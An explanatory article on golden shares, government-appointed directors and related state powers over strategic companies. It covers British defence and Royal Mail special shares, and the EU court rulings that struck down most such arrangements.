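# Golden shares and government-appointed directors: how states keep reserved powers over strategic companies

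## What are golden shares and government-appointed directors?

A golden share, or special share, gives its holder a veto or other special rights over named company decisions. It usually has a token face value, such as £1. The holder is normally a government, and the company is often one it used to own. A government-appointed director is a board member chosen by the state rather than elected by the ordinary shareholders. Both give the state some say in a business that other people own and run. When the state has a right to block, approve or order a specified decision, that right is a reserved power.

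Golden shares became prominent in Britain in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government was selling state industries, and other European governments soon adopted their own versions, according to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a 2026 briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute. The EU's court later struck down most of the arrangements it reviewed. Interest has since revived. In June 2025 the US government took a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. People have also begun to propose similar state powers over developers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work.

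### How shareholders and directors divide power

Each share in a company normally carries a vote at shareholders' meetings and a claim on any profits the company pays out. Britain's *Companies Act 2006* gives every share one vote unless the company's constitution, called its articles of association, provides otherwise. The nearest equivalent in the United States is the certificate of incorporation, or charter. Details vary by country, but this section starts with British law because the golden share developed under it.

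Shareholders pass an ordinary resolution with a simple majority of the votes cast at the meeting, and a special resolution with at least 75% of them. They can remove a director before the end of a term by ordinary resolution, even if the director's agreement with the company provides otherwise. They need a special resolution to change the company's articles.

Directors run the company between shareholder meetings, and shareholders have little power to interfere. Under the *Model Articles for Private Companies Limited by Shares*, the template British law supplies for companies without their own rules, shareholders need a special resolution to make the directors do something or refrain from it. The resolution does not undo what the directors have already done. Large listed companies divide power in much the same way, so most business decisions never reach a shareholder vote.

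### The golden share and its alternatives

A golden share stops certain rules in a company's articles of association, its constitution, from being changed without the government's consent. Ordinarily, holders of 75% of the votes could delete any rule. Article 11 of BAE Systems' *Articles of Association* (2025) prevents this at the British defence manufacturer through a single £1 share that only a government minister or the minister's nominee may hold. Any change to the articles listed in article 11 counts as a change to the rights of that share, so it takes effect only with the minister's written consent. The list includes article 11 itself. Otherwise, shareholders could delete that article first and then change the others.

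This kind of lock protects only what is in the articles. Some golden shares also give the state a veto over specific business decisions. Rolls-Royce's *Articles of Association* (2022) bar the engine maker's board from disposing of a quarter or more of the group, or of its submarine nuclear propulsion business, without the minister's prior written consent.

Writers often use the term more loosely. Oxera's *One share, one vote?* (2005), an article by an economics consultancy, points out that a government can hold special rights without owning a single share, and *Recent Golden Share Cases in the Jurisprudence of the Court of Justice* applies the name to rules of public law that favour the state. The count depends on the definition. In *Government Control of Privatized Firms* (2008), Bortolotti and Faccio found golden shares in 62.5% of 104 privatised companies in developed economies at the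 end of 1996, but their definition includes ownership limits and nationality rules. The state had special powers, such as vetoes or the right to appoint directors, in only 39% of the companies.

States also use other instruments for similar purposes, alongside a golden share or instead of one. An ownership cap limits the shares or votes that one holder, or all foreign holders together, may have. A blocking minority is a voting stake large enough to defeat resolutions that need more than a simple majority. In Britain, this is just over 25% of the votes cast. The German law on Volkswagen set a lower threshold, giving a blocking minority to any holder of 20%.

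States can use two instruments without owning any shares. Investment screening is a legal power to review, condition or block acquisitions on security grounds. A national security agreement is a contract in which a company accepts duties to a government, often as a condition of approval for a takeover. Full ownership is the opposite extreme, in which the state holds all the shares, elects the whole board and takes all the profits and losses.

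### One company, four decisions

A hypothetical company has one billion ordinary shares, which investors trade at £10 each, and one special share, which a minister holds. The articles cap any single shareholding at 15%, and that cap cannot be changed without the minister's consent. The board has eleven directors. If every shareholder votes, an ordinary resolution needs 500,000,001 votes and a special resolution needs 750,000,000, so a minority of 250,000,001 can block a special resolution. If holders of only 600 million shares vote, the blocking minority falls to 150,000,001.

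With only one instrument at a time, the state's reach over four decisions would be as follows.

| Instrument | Takeover bid | Factory closure | Move of headquarters | Choice of chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special share locking a 15% cap | Can block | None | None, unless the locked articles fix the location | None, unless the locked articles limit who may serve |
| Blocking minority | Cannot stop a bidder from buying the other shares | None | Can block if the articles fix the location | None |
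| One director in eleven | One vote on the board's response | One vote | One vote | One vote |
| Security agreement | Only what the contract covers | Only what the contract covers | Only what the contract covers | Only what the contract covers |
| Investment screening | Can block or attach conditions | Only as a condition of an acquisition | Only as a condition of an acquisition | Only as a condition of an acquisition |
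| Full ownership | No sale without the state | Can order or forbid | Can order or forbid | Can replace the board |

In the simplest kind of takeover bid, the bidder makes an offer to each shareholder, so the company holds no vote on it. The bidder here may buy up to 150 million shares. To buy more, it must have the cap removed, which requires a special resolution and the minister's consent. The minister can refuse even if all one billion votes are in favour. Without the special share, the state could still defend the cap by voting down the special resolution, but the necessary stake would cost about £2.5 billion. If the articles contained no cap, even that stake would not keep the bidder out, because the bidder could buy a majority from the other shareholders and then choose the board.

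Some companies cap the votes a shareholder can cast but not the shares it can own. The European Commission's *Report on the Proportionality Principle in the European Union* distinguishes between these two kinds of cap. If a company with 1 billion shares had a 15% voting cap, a bidder could buy 600 million shares but cast only 150 million votes. Small investors holding the other 400 million shares would outvote the bidder, which would have 60% of the capital but only about 27% of the votes. Investment screening does not depend on a company's articles, but a screening law that covers only foreign buyers does not restrict domestic bidders.

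Closing a factory is ordinary management, so the board can do it without a special resolution. The state's director may hear of the plan early and argue against it, but may still lose the vote ten to one. The locked cap doesn't affect the decision, and a blocking minority doesn't help because there is no special resolution to block. Opponents of the closure would have to pass a special resolution themselves, with 750 million votes, to order the directors to keep the plant open.

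A government can use a special share to block a plant closure only if the share's terms explicitly cover closures. The Rolls-Royce clause probably wouldn't apply, because it covers disposals, and a company that shuts a plant but keeps the site and machines has not disposed of anything. The U.S. Steel share goes further, as ECGI lists a power to block the relocation of assets among its terms. A security agreement can also prevent a closure if the company has promised to keep the plant open and the government is willing to enforce the promise. Getting that promise is difficult, and governments have the most leverage when a buyer needs their approval.

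Who can block a move of the headquarters depends on the company's articles. Bortolotti and Faccio found provisions that fixed the location of headquarters or the nationality of directors in just under 10% of the privatised companies they studied. If the articles of the example company required a head office in Britain, a move abroad would need a special resolution, which a blocking minority could defeat. If changing that article also required the special shareholder's consent, the minister could refuse it. If the articles did not fix the location, the directors could decide on the move themselves, as they would for a factory.

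The board also picks the chief executive. Shareholders who dislike the choice can remove directors by ordinary resolution, but a quarter of the votes is not enough to pass or block one. A special share can restrict who is eligible for the job. According to a stock exchange notice from BAE Systems, the minister agreed to a rule that the chief executive must be British. The share does not let the minister choose among the British candidates.

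Some governments have held stronger rights over boards. Oxera notes that the Dutch state could nominate members of the supervisory boards of KPN, a telecommunications company, and TNT, a postal company. Bortolotti and Faccio report that the government's representative on the board of Thomson-CSF, a French defence company, could veto any board resolution, a much stronger power than a single vote on an eleven-member board.

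### Profits, votes and vetoes

Shares can carry three separate rights: a claim on profits, a vote on resolutions, and a veto over named matters. Suppose the example company pays a dividend of £1 billion. A pension fund with 10% of the ordinary shares receives £100 million and has 100 million votes on every resolution, but no veto. The minister receives no dividend and has no votes, but can keep the cap in place even if every other shareholder votes to remove it.

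BAE Systems has similar terms. The minister may attend shareholders' meetings and may speak when the business concerns the protected articles, but may not vote. If the company is wound up, the minister gets the £1 back before other shareholders recover their capital, and has no other claim to capital or profits.

Companies can split the rights in other ways. Non-voting preference shares carry a claim on profits without a vote. Double voting rights, which exist in France, give two votes to each share that has stayed registered to the same holder for a set period, without increasing its claim on profits. A government that owns ordinary shares as well as a special share has all three rights, so it helps to identify which one it is using.

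Investors tend to object to separating control from the claim on profits. The report for the European Commission cites an earlier expert group's argument that the people who bear the gains and losses of a decision are best placed to make it, so control should follow the claim on profits. A minister with a £1 share can block a takeover that would enrich every other shareholder, and lose nothing by doing so. The usual defence is that the state is protecting something the share price does not measure, such as security of supply. That is a reasonable argument for some public power, but not necessarily for a veto. Oxera argues that an independent regulator can often pursue the same goals with less restriction.

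A veto has another limit, which matters more to a government with plans for the company: it can stop an action but cannot order one. The minister can only refuse what somebody else has proposed. A minister who wants the company to build a shipyard would need a special resolution, a contract, a statute or control of the board. A veto does not prevent neglect either, because a board can underinvest in a factory for ten years without taking a decision that needs the minister's consent.

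A veto can give a government influence beyond its formal terms, because a company that badly wants consent may offer a promise about jobs or investment in return, which the government can then enforce as a contract. A government can also hold other rights alongside the veto. According to ECGI, the Australian shipbuilder Austal gave its government information and veto rights over its defence shipbuilding subsidiary in 2025, along with a call option (a right to buy) that the government can exercise if control changes.

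### Why privatising governments wanted one

Governments that sold companies in the 1980s wanted private owners to run them, but did not always want to accept any buyer. When Britain sold the carmaker Jaguar in 1984, it kept a golden share. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1986), the official record of the British Parliament, the share protected a 15% limit on individual shareholdings, which shielded Jaguar from unwelcome bids in its "formative years". It was due to lapse at the end of 1990. Governments had more lasting concerns about utilities. Oxera mentions security of supply, universal access and the effect of prices on poorer customers. It adds that governments might have been less willing to sell companies without special rights.

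Ministers also had a reason to keep the powers narrow. In a paper that the Margaret Thatcher Foundation has published, Treasury officials warned that each extra constraint on a privatised industry would weaken the benefits of selling it. They assumed that the government would eventually give up the special shares. A decade after the Jaguar answer, another minister still described the powers as "specific limited powers" over a company's future ownership, control or conduct (Hansard, 1996). The government has kept some of the shares for decades. BAE Systems' articles still included the minister's £1 share when shareholders last amended them, in May 2025.

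## What can British ministers do with their special shares?

British ministers hold most of their known special shares in defence companies, where they can use them to keep foreign investors from taking control. At BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, the shares protect a limit of about 15% on any single foreign holding, along with rules on how many directors must be British. The Rolls-Royce share also lets ministers veto large disposals. At Devonport Royal Dockyard, which maintains the navy's submarines, the defence secretary can outvote the owner in an emergency, whereas the other two shares only let ministers block actions.

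### From twelve companies to 30, and down again

In December 1987 the government held special shares in twelve privatised companies, including British Telecom, British Gas, Rolls-Royce and Jaguar, according to a Treasury minister's answer in Hansard (1987). Gordon Brown, then an opposition MP, had asked for the conditions and expiry date of each share, and the minister referred him to the companies' articles of association.

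By January 1995 the list in Hansard (1995) had grown to 30 companies. Four of the original twelve were no longer on it, but the sale of the electricity industry had added 19. The Treasury minister who supplied the list said it was impossible to define in advance when the government would use its rights.

A third answer, in Hansard (2003), gave a total of 25. British Telecom and the twelve regional electricity companies had left the list, and Eurostar and National Air Traffic Services had joined it. The minister could not value the shares because nobody can trade them. Departments were checking whether their shares complied with European law after rulings by the EU's court, including one against the share in the airport operator BAA.

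The Ministry of Defence's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) lists seven special shares of £1 each at 31 March 2026:

- Devonport Royal Dockyard Limited
- Rosyth Royal Dockyard Limited
- QinetiQ Group plc
- QinetiQ Holdings Limited
- QinetiQ Limited
- BAE Systems Marine (Holdings) Limited
- Exolum Pipeline System Ltd

Three of the seven special shares are in companies belonging to the defence technology group QinetiQ. The list covers only one department, so it should be compared with the five shares that the ministry held in 2003. Since then, the ministry has added shares in two more QinetiQ companies and in Exolum, and has taken full ownership of AWE, the nuclear weapons company.

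The defence ministry's list omits BAE Systems plc and Rolls-Royce because their shares are held elsewhere in government. In 2003 the trade department was responsible for both. BAE Systems' current articles allow only the business and trade secretary, or that minister's nominee, to hold its share. Rolls-Royce's 2022 articles name the business secretary but also allow any other minister or a person acting for the Crown to hold the share. The business department almost certainly still has the Rolls-Royce share, since the defence ministry does not list it.

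The business secretary therefore holds the special share in BAE Systems itself, and the defence secretary holds the one in its marine subsidiary.

### What the BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce articles allow

Both companies' articles contain a "cardinal principle" that the company should remain under United Kingdom control, but they differ in how strongly they protect it.

| | BAE Systems | Rolls-Royce |
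|---|---|---|
| Largest single foreign holding | 15% of the votes | Just under 15% of the votes |
| Chief executive | Must be British | Must be British, American or an EU citizen |
| Chair | Must be British if an executive; if the chair and deputy chair are both non-executive, one must be British | Must be British if the chief executive is not; otherwise may also be American or an EU citizen |
| Board | Majority British | At least half British |
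| Sale of assets | No veto | Consent needed to dispose of a quarter or more of the group, or of its submarine nuclear business |
| Voluntary winding up | No veto | Consent needed |

The board of BAE Systems enforces the cap on foreign ownership. If the directors believe that a foreign investor has more than 15% of the votes, they must order a sale of the excess within 21 days. The shares named in the order lose their votes immediately. If the investor does not comply, the directors must sell the shares at the best price they can reasonably get and hand over the proceeds. Their decisions are final, and they don't have to give reasons. The minister cannot order a sale under this article, so the protection depends on the directors enforcing the cap.

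Under the BAE Systems rules, a company based in Britain still counts as foreign if foreigners make up a third of its directors or hold more than 30% of its votes. This stops an overseas buyer from avoiding the rules by setting up a British company to make the bid.

The cap leaves two gaps. It does not apply to a buyer that is British under these rules, so the business secretary could not use the share to stop a British rival from buying all of BAE Systems. It also does not limit foreign investors' combined holding. Seven of them with 14% each could own 98% of the company if they had no agreement to act together. The articles used to prevent this with a 49.5% limit on combined foreign holdings, but the trade secretary agreed to remove it in March 2002, according to BAE Systems (2002). In the same announcement, the government gave up its right to appoint a director.

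Ministers can also relax the rules for a particular case. At both companies, the board can suspend or change most of the protected articles without asking the other shareholders, if the special shareholder approves. The board and minister cannot lower the foreign limit below 15% this way, but they could raise it for a buyer they both liked. I expect this to matter in a negotiation, since a foreign bidder with the board's support needs only the minister's approval to exceed the limit.

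Rolls-Royce's nationality rules are looser, but they include extra safeguards for secret work. Whenever the chief executive is not British, the board must set up a security committee consisting only of British directors with the necessary clearances. The head of the submarine nuclear business must also be British.

Rolls-Royce needs the minister's consent to sell a business that accounts for at least 25% of the net assets or average profits of the group, or of the nuclear business alone. A sale can also need consent because of its price. Connected sales count as one, so that the company can't avoid the veto by selling a business in small pieces. A share issue also counts as a sale if it makes Rolls-Royce lose control of a large enough subsidiary. If the minister asks, the auditors determine the figures. Transfers within the group are exempt.

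BAE Systems' articles contain no similar provision, so the board could sell a major division without asking the business secretary, although other laws and contracts might prevent the sale. The defence secretary's share in the marine subsidiary may cover part of this gap, depending on that company's articles.

### The power to outvote a dockyard's owner

The defence secretary holds one special share in Devonport Royal Dockyard Limited, whose parent is the defence contractor Babcock. The minister can use it to overrule the votes of all 5,350,001 ordinary shares in "certain extreme circumstances", according to the company's *Annual report and financial statements* (2026). Article 6 of the company's articles defines those circumstances.

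Of the three, this comes closest to a power to step in. A minister who could outvote Babcock on the choice of directors could replace the board. Whether a minister can do so depends on article 6. The Ministry of Defence says the voting rights across its seven shares are available only in "specific and limited circumstances".

The ministry normally gets what it needs from Devonport through contracts, and the special share is there for a breakdown that the contracts cannot handle. The dockyard had revenue of £1.87 billion in 2025–26, mainly from the ministry, for maintaining ships and submarines. When it published its accounts, Devonport Royal Dockyard Limited was negotiating a new agreement to run until March 2032.

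### Why some shares had expiry dates

Some special shares, like Jaguar's, were meant to give a newly privatised company time to settle, while others protected lasting interests. Fourteen of the 30 shares listed in Hansard in 1995 had expiry dates. Twelve were in the regional electricity companies and ran to 31 March 1995, and two were in British Technology Group companies and ran to 31 March 1997. The Hansard listing gives no reasons for the dates, but the most likely explanation is that the shares were meant as temporary protection.

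The special shares in British Aerospace, Rolls-Royce and the shipbuilder VSEL had no expiry date, probably because concern about who controls a warship builder or an engine maker does not end after five years. Defence does not explain every such case, though, because the electricity generators National Power and PowerGen also had undated shares.

If ministers do nothing, a special share with an expiry date lapses, and the government would need the company's agreement to extend it. A share without an expiry date continues. The ministers who hold the BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce shares can have the companies redeem them for £1 at any time, but have little incentive to do so. Keeping a share costs the government almost nothing, while a minister who gives one up may get the blame for a later takeover. After the special shares in the twelve regional electricity companies ended, buyers took over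 all but one of the companies within two years, according to the Financial Times comment piece *Golden shares*.

### What the Royal Mail share blocks

In April 2025 the government obtained a new golden share in Royal Mail, which the Czech investor Daniel Křetínský's EP Group was buying. The share lets ministers veto certain strategic decisions, most notably moving the company's headquarters or tax residence abroad, according to *The rise of golden shares* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields.

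The government had no Royal Mail shares left to sell, so it could not write the terms into a privatisation as it had in the 1980s. But it could review the takeover on national security grounds, and the business department negotiated the golden share with EP Group before the government approved the deal. Freshfields notes that the formal security order only required Royal Mail, in general terms, to keep providing services that support national security. The veto over headquarters and tax residence came from the separate negotiation with EP Group.

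The Royal Mail share serves a broader purpose than the older ones at BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce, because a company's tax residence has more to do with public revenue than with defence. But keeping the headquarters in Britain does not keep a particular sorting office open or hold down the price of a stamp. To do either, the government would need regulation or a specific promise from the owner.

### When the ministry owns the whole company

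The Ministry of Defence owns all of AWE, the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters and the chipmaker Octric Semiconductors (bought in September 2024). Its accounts give no reason for choosing full ownership, but the terms of the special shares suggest what powers the ministry would have lacked otherwise.

The biggest difference is that, as the sole shareholder of Sheffield Forgemasters, the ministry can supply the capital for a new forge and choose directors who will build it. With only a veto, it could not make a private owner build one. The ministry valued its investment in Sheffield Forgemasters at £592 million in March 2026, up from £380 million a year earlier. Octric's value rose from £21 million to £59 million.

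Special shares are also weak when a company becomes insolvent. Rolls-Royce needs the minister's consent for a voluntary winding up, but that veto does not pay the company's debts or stop creditors from going to court. If a small supplier makes a part that the armed forces cannot get elsewhere, and no private owner wants to keep the business going, a special share does very little to protect the supply of that part.

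If the ministry owns a company outright, it has to fund the business, cover its losses and find people who can run it. A contract may achieve the same result more cheaply when the private owner is profitable and willing to invest. Devonport made a profit of £138 million in 2025–26, before a one-off pension charge, and spent £62 million on property, plant and equipment. The ministry has less reason to buy the dockyard when it has a contract to pay for the work and a special share for emergencies.

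AWE shows that the choice can change. It was on the special-share list in 2003, and the ministry now owns it outright.

### Calls to bring golden shares back

The House of Commons defence committee called on the government to reinstate golden shares across defence companies after Cobham, owned by a US private equity firm, bid $3.6 billion for Ultra Electronics. The Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat wanted the government to take a golden share and a 25.1% stake in the chip designer Arm, which its owner, SoftBank, was planning to list in New York after a sale to Nvidia had collapsed. The Financial Times reported both proposals and opposed most of what the committee and Tugendhat wanted.

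A share like the one in BAE Systems would probably have stopped Cobham's bid for Ultra. Cobham was a British company, but its American ownership would have made it foreign under the BAE Systems rules, so it could not have held more than 15% of Ultra without the minister's approval. Tugendhat's proposal for Arm would have combined a 25.1% stake, which is just enough to block a special resolution, with a golden share, which could have covered other decisions, such as where to list, if its terms mentioned them.

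The Financial Times objected that a veto over takeovers takes away other shareholders' chance to sell, which is an especially serious loss in Britain because takeovers are so common there. It also argued that state shares harm companies' performance. Its main example, the rush of bids for the electricity companies, supports the first objection much better than the second, because the bids suggest that the golden shares had been keeping buyers away but do not show that the companies had been badly run. The newspaper accepted that national security can justify vetoes, but opposed extending them to technology companies.

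Reinstating the shares across a whole industry would also be difficult in practice. When the government sold British Aerospace and Rolls-Royce, it could write their articles before investors bought in. Ultra and Arm already had private owners, who would have had to accept new restrictions on their property. Royal Mail's buyer accepted such restrictions while waiting for approval of its takeover. A company with no deal pending has no such reason to agree, so the government would have to offer it something, buy enough shares to change the articles, or pass a law.

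## Why did the EU's court strike down most golden shares?

The European Court of Justice struck down most of the golden shares it reviewed because they let ministers block investments or company decisions without telling investors in advance what would lead to a refusal. The court accepted that a government may protect essential supplies such as gas and oil, as long as its powers are narrow and a judge can check how it uses them. Belgium's shares in two energy companies met that standard, but France's share in the oil company Elf did not. The court also struck down Britain's share in the airport operator BAA, after Britain declined to give any public-interest reason for it.

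In these rulings, the court assumed that state powers over a company deter investors. The evidence for this is strong for ownership caps, which kept bidders away from Britain's regional electricity companies until 1995, but much weaker for vetoes over management decisions.

### The rule on capital and the court's test

Article 63 of the EU treaty bans any restriction on moving capital between member states, or between the EU and the rest of the world. Older judgments call it Article 73b or Article 56, its numbers in earlier treaties. Buying shares counts as moving capital, whether the buyer wants to help run the company or only to earn a return.

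The court applied the same test in two judgments of 4 June 2002, the European Court of Justice's *Commission v Belgium* (2002) and the European Court of Justice's *Commission v France* (2002):

1. Does the measure restrict investment? It is enough that it could dissuade investors from other member states, even if it treats domestic and foreign investors alike.
2. Does the government have an acceptable reason? It can use the treaty's exceptions for public policy and public security. If the measure applies to everyone regardless of nationality, it can also rely on an "overriding" requirement of the general interest.
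3. Is the measure suitable for achieving that aim?
4. Does it go further than necessary?

Governments cannot decide for themselves what counts as public security, and they can invoke it only when there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society". If investors need approval before they buy, the government must also base its decisions on objective criteria that the companies know in advance, and anyone affected must be able to challenge a refusal.

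Governments usually lost at the first step, because almost any special power could deter some investors. They often won at the second, so most cases depended on whether the government had taken more power than it needed.

### Why Belgium won and France lost

Belgium held golden shares in SNTC, which owned pipelines, and in the gas company Distrigaz. Each company had to notify the energy minister before it sold, pledged or changed the use of its main pipelines or other strategic assets, and the minister had 21 days to object. The minister could also send two non-voting representatives to the board. If they thought a board decision conflicted with national energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. The request suspended the decision, which became final unless the minister annulled it within eight working days.

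France had a much broader power over Elf. Shareholders needed the economy minister's approval each time they wanted to go above a tenth, a fifth or a third of the company's capital or votes. The minister could also oppose the sale or pledging of majority stakes in four subsidiaries, including Elf-Gabon and Elf-Congo. The government argued that in a serious oil crisis it would have to requisition Elf's crude reserves abroad, and that it could do so only if the company's top management stayed in France.

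The court accepted that both governments had a legitimate aim, but the French decree referred only to "the national interest", so investors could not tell when the minister would refuse.

| | Belgian energy shares (survived) | Elf share (fell) |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of the company's own shares | No power | Prior approval at three thresholds |
| Assets covered | Pipelines and other strategic energy assets | Majority stakes in four named subsidiaries |
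| Grounds for refusal | Harm to the national interest in energy, or conflict with energy policy | The national interest |
| Time limits | 21 days for assets; four and then eight working days for board decisions | The court mentioned none |
| Reasons and court review | The minister had to give reasons, which courts could review | The court mentioned neither |

The French decree on Elf named the protected assets, and the minister could only object to their sale, so companies did not need to seek approval first. The court counted the lack of prior approval in Belgium's favour, but neither feature saved the French decree because nothing limited the minister's grounds for objecting.

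The Belgian and French texts were more alike than the results suggest. The Belgian decrees let the minister object to any transaction the minister considered harmful to the national interest in energy, which is only a little more precise than the French wording. The decrees contained the deadlines, but the judges relied on what the Belgian government told them about the duty to give reasons and the right to go to court. The Commission did not dispute those points, and it might have won if it had.

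The Commission's main objection was that a veto does not increase the supply of gas. It wanted Belgium to encourage long-term supply contracts, license companies or set precise standards for them instead. The court replied that planning might not allow a quick enough reaction in a crisis, and that detailed standards could restrict companies more than an occasional objection. The Commission had to show that a less restrictive measure would have worked, and it had not done so.

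France had offered a compromise before the case reached court. Its draft amendment would have required the minister's approval only when a shareholding might disrupt the country's oil supplies. The Commission considered this inadequate, and the court ruled on the original decree. The amendment would have made the grounds for refusal clearer to investors, but they would still have needed permission to buy shares.

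### Britain's company-law argument for BAA

Britain tried to win its case at the first step. When it privatised BAA in 1987, it kept a £1 special share. The company needed the transport secretary's consent to wind itself up, sell one of its main airports or give up control of a subsidiary that owned one. Its articles also barred investors, except certain permitted holders, from holding more than 15% of the votes.

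The British government argued that its special share in BAA was ordinary company law. Companies could issue several classes of shares with different rights, and non-voting shares were common. BAA's articles treated British and foreign investors alike, so in the government's view they did not restrict anyone's access to the market. The government warned that if the court could strike down this share, it could strike down any class of shares with stronger voting rights than another, and ordinary shareholders could then use the treaty to renegotiate the terms on which they had bought.

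The European Court of Justice rejected the argument in its BAA judgment, *Kommission der Europäischen Gemeinschaften gegen Vereinigtes Königreich Grossbritannien und Nordirland* (2003). Under the Airports Act 1986, the transport secretary had to approve BAA's articles, so the restrictions came from the state's use of public authority even though they were in a company document. The court also held that a cap can deter foreign investors even when it applies to domestic investors too.

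Britain had expressly declined to offer a public-interest justification, so it lost without the court considering whether a golden share is an acceptable way to protect airports. That was a risky choice, since such a defence had succeeded less than a year earlier in the energy case, where Britain had intervened on Belgium's side.

The government redeemed its BAA golden share in October 2003, and the company removed the 15% cap in July 2004, according to Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2005), a study for the European Commission. The Commission closed the case in October 2004 (European Commission, 2004). By then Britain had also redeemed its golden shares in National Grid, ScottishPower and Scottish Hydro-Electric, according to Oxera's earlier article.

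### What Volkswagen lost and kept

Germany controlled Volkswagen through a 1960 law, without a special share. The law contained three unusual rules, which the court described in a press release, the European Court of Justice's *The Volkswagen Law restricts the free movement of capital* (2007):

- No shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes.
- Resolutions that normally needed a 75% majority needed 80%.
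- The federal government and the state of Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory board, as long as they held any shares at all.

The first two rules applied to all shareholders, but they particularly suited one with 20%. The federal government and Lower Saxony each had that much when Germany passed the law, and Lower Saxony still did in 2007. If a rival carmaker had bought 60% of Volkswagen, the cap would have cut its votes to 20%, no more than Lower Saxony had. Lower Saxony could also have blocked any resolution that needed an 80% majority. The court held that together the two rules gave public shareholders more influence than their investment would normally give them, and that this could deter other investors. It objected to the right to appoint board members for the same reason.

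Germany said the law protected workers, jobs and small shareholders. The court did not dismiss these aims, but found that Germany had not explained why the state needed a permanent privileged position to achieve them.

Germany repealed the voting cap and the appointment rights but kept the 80% rule. The Commission thought all three had to be repealed, so it went back to court and asked for fines. The court refused in October 2013 because Germany had complied with the first ruling, according to MLex's *Judgment in C-95/12 Commission v Germany* (2013).

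The second ruling was narrow. The judges read their 2007 decision as condemning the combination of the cap and the blocking minority, so removing the cap was enough. They did not decide whether a 20% blocking minority would be lawful by itself. *Recent Golden Share Cases in the Jurisprudence of the Court of Justice* calls the reasoning "rather formal" and warns against drawing any definite conclusion from it.

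A carmaker with 60% of the shares could now use all its votes and win any resolution that needs a simple majority. But in practice Lower Saxony kept a valuable power, because it could still block the most important resolutions with 20%, while a shareholder in an ordinary German company would need about 25%.

### Eighteen rulings and two survivors

ECGI counts 18 rulings on golden shares between 2000 and 2013, with only two arrangements surviving, but does not name the two. One must be the Belgian energy regime. The other is probably Volkswagen's 20% blocking minority, because the Commission lost that case too. If so, the blocking minority survived without the court testing whether it was proportionate.

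The Essent case, also decided in October 2013, is another possible exception, though a less likely one. The court considered a Dutch ban on selling energy distribution networks to private owners and accepted that the reasons for the ban could justify restricting the free movement of capital. It distinguished Essent from the golden share cases because the Netherlands had not privatised the networks, though some writers group them together.

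Special rights were still common when the court began to strike them down. According to Oxera, a 2004 Commission survey found them in 141 companies, even though governments had already abolished many.

The other rulings mostly confirmed that the court would reject golden shares that gave officials broad discretion. Spain required prior approval for major decisions at five privatised groups, and lost on the same day as Britain. According to the European Court of Justice's press release, *The Court finds against the Spanish and United Kingdom rules* (2003), a tobacco company and a commercial bank did not provide public services, so supply concerns could not justify control over them. The court accepted those concerns for oil, electricity and telecommunications, but found that Spain had given officials too much discretion, even though the scheme would expire after ten years. The court's own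 adviser had recommended dismissing the action against Spain, according to the European Court of Justice's *The Advocate General proposes that the Court of Justice should dismiss* (2003).

Italy lost in 2009 over a right to oppose shareholdings of 5% or more in strategic companies. Portugal lost three times in 2010 and 2011, over Portugal Telecom and the energy companies EDP and Galp. Greece lost in 2012 over a requirement for official approval of holdings above 20%.

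The Portuguese cases made it even harder to argue that a golden share is a private matter. Portugal had used its majority stake to write special rights into companies' articles before selling shares, and the court treated those rights as state measures. But in the EDP case it also suggested that a right to appoint a director might be acceptable if it were open to any shareholder with a large enough minority stake. It is less clear how the court would rule if a government bought shares at the market price and negotiated extra rights as other investors do. One of the court's advisers has argued that the treaty binds governments even when they act as market participants. The question matters more now that governments are negotiating golden shares with companies they never owned.

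Another unsettled point is how far these rulings protect buyers from outside the EU. The court has usually relied on free movement of capital, which protects investors from anywhere in the world. In the Greek case, it relied only on freedom of establishment, the right to set up and run businesses in other member states, which does not protect investors from outside the EU. A state might therefore be able to keep some vetoes against American or Chinese buyers that it could not use against French ones. But a non-EU buyer can often avoid such a veto by investing through a company established in the EU.

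### Full ownership and defence

A state can still own a company outright, because Article 345 of the treaty leaves the system of property ownership to member states. The court has said that the treaties prevent neither nationalisation nor privatisation. But once a government has sold a company, it cannot use that article to defend the special powers it kept. A government that wants to keep control may therefore decide not to sell at all.

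Defence companies get more protection. Article 346 lets a member state take measures it considers necessary to protect essential security interests connected with producing or trading arms. In a summary of the May 2003 rulings, Davies saw little chance that the Commission would pursue golden shares in defence companies such as Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems.

Without a defence exception, those two companies' limits on foreign shareholders would have been harder to justify than BAA's cap. Because they discriminate by nationality, Britain would have had to show that they were necessary for public security or public policy, and could not have relied on the general interest. Britain has since left the EU, so its new golden shares, such as the one in Royal Mail, do not have to pass the court's test.

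### Do state powers keep investors away?

The court held that a potential deterrent effect was enough, even though Portugal pointed out that Galp had several foreign shareholders. It did not require proof that a particular golden share had deterred anyone. This is a reasonable legal rule, because deterred bids are hard to count, but it leaves open how large the effect is.

The best evidence comes from the twelve regional electricity companies in England and Wales. Golden shares protected a 15% ownership cap at each company until 31 March 1995. Oxera studied what happened after they expired. Southern Company, an American firm, announced the first successful bid that July. By April 1997, eleven of the companies had changed hands, seven of them to American buyers. The government blocked a bid for the twelfth, Southern Electric, on competition grounds.

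Oxera also studied the companies' share prices, adjusted for movements in the wider stock market. Prices did not move unusually on the day the golden shares expired, as investors had known the date since the companies were floated in 1990. They had reacted earlier, on 14 December 1994, when the conglomerate Trafalgar House said it was considering an offer for Northern Electric, in the expectation that the golden share would soon expire. Northern Electric's shares rose by 10% relative to the market. Shares in the other eleven companies rose by an average of 6.6%, which suggests that investors now saw all of them as possible targets.

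Trafalgar's bid lapsed in March 1995, shortly before the golden shares expired, but other bids soon followed. Some might have been made for other reasons, as the electricity companies had plenty of cash and were a convenient size to buy. But the cap had made a takeover almost impossible, and the timing of the rush is hard to explain without it.

The government gave up similar golden shares in nine of the ten English and Welsh water and sewerage companies on 1 January 1995, and in the tenth the following year. Buyers took over only two of the companies by the end of 1996, and two more by the end of 2000. Analysts at the time pointed to the cost of improving water quality and stricter regulation as deterrents.

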